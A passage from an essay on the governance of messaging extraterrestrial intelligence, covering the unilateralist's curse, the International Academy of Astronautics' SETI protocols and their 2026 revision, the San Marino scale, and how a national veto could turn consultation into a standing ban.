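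The curse gives a group that finds it is more enthusiastic about transmitting than its peers a reason to doubt its own judgement and let a wider body decide, though it does not show that transmitting is wrong. Even Cortellesi accepts part of this argument. He describes METI as a commons problem, in which a few people's actions affect everyone, and thinks the SETI community should discourage individuals from transmitting on their own.

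The closest thing to a rule is the International Academy of Astronautics' 1989 declaration, which covers only replies. A 1995 draft would, according to Zaitsev, have required the United Nations General Assembly to approve any decision to send signals. A shorter version of the declaration followed in 2010.

The Academy's SETI committee began another revision in 2022. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes how the clause on replies changed between drafts. An October 2024 draft had stronger wording than the 2010 version, and an August 2025 draft offered a milder alternative for discussion. By September 2025, the draft again said plainly that no reply should be sent until consultations were complete. The committee approved the text in a vote that ended in January 2026. *A New Version of the SETI Protocols* (Denning, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) describes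 the approval rate as very high.

The version that the International Academy of Astronautics issued on 1 June 2026 asks searchers to cooperate with consultations, through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, on whether to reply and what to say. In the press release, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) describes replying as a decision that belongs to all of humanity. It also says that more than 350 researchers and practitioners were involved in the update, which overstates participation. According to Garrett and colleagues, the committee invited more than 350 people to comment on the August draft, and 30 responded.

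The declaration has no legal force, and the drafters decided not to ask institutions to sign it. It also leaves the procedure for consultations to a separate agreement. The 1989 declaration did the same, and Garrett and colleagues still list those procedures as future work.

The declaration excludes unprompted messages, so its rules are strictest for the people who would know most about whom they were contacting. An astronomer who has found a civilisation and studied its signal should wait for the United Nations before replying, while someone who has found nobody can transmit to any star at any time. Replies are much more likely to reach somebody, which could justify the stricter rules. But an unprompted message could reach a civilisation that has chosen to hide, while a reply goes only to one that has already revealed itself.

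In February 2015, a group of scientists and others, including Brin and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, tried to close this gap by publishing a statement that called for a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion before anybody sent a message. No such discussion took place before the messages to Luyten's Star in 2017 and 2018.

A consultation would need a way to grade messages, since few people would want the United Nations to debate every amateur transmission. One candidate is the San Marino scale, which SETI researchers introduced in 2005. As de Vladar describes it, the scale gives a transmission up to 5 points for its strength compared with the Sun's radio output. It also gives 1 point for a beacon with no message, rising to 5 for a deliberate reply to extraterrestrials. Zaitsev objects that the scale ranks imaginary dangers, unlike the Richter scale, which measures earthquakes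 that have happened. His objection is fair if people read the score as a measure of harm. But the score could still help decide which transmissions need wider approval, because it roughly indicates how conspicuous and deliberate they are.

Zaitsev's more serious worry is that consultation would become a permanent ban. Some researchers would reply only to peaceful civilisations, but no signal could prove that its sender was peaceful, because a hostile civilisation could send the same friendly message. Giving every country a veto could have the same effect. Suppose that sending is a good idea and each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting. If any member could veto the decision, the chance of approval would be about one in 20,000. A majority vote would avoid both this problem and the unilateralist's curse, but it would protect Earth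 only if the governments that control the large transmitters enforced the result.
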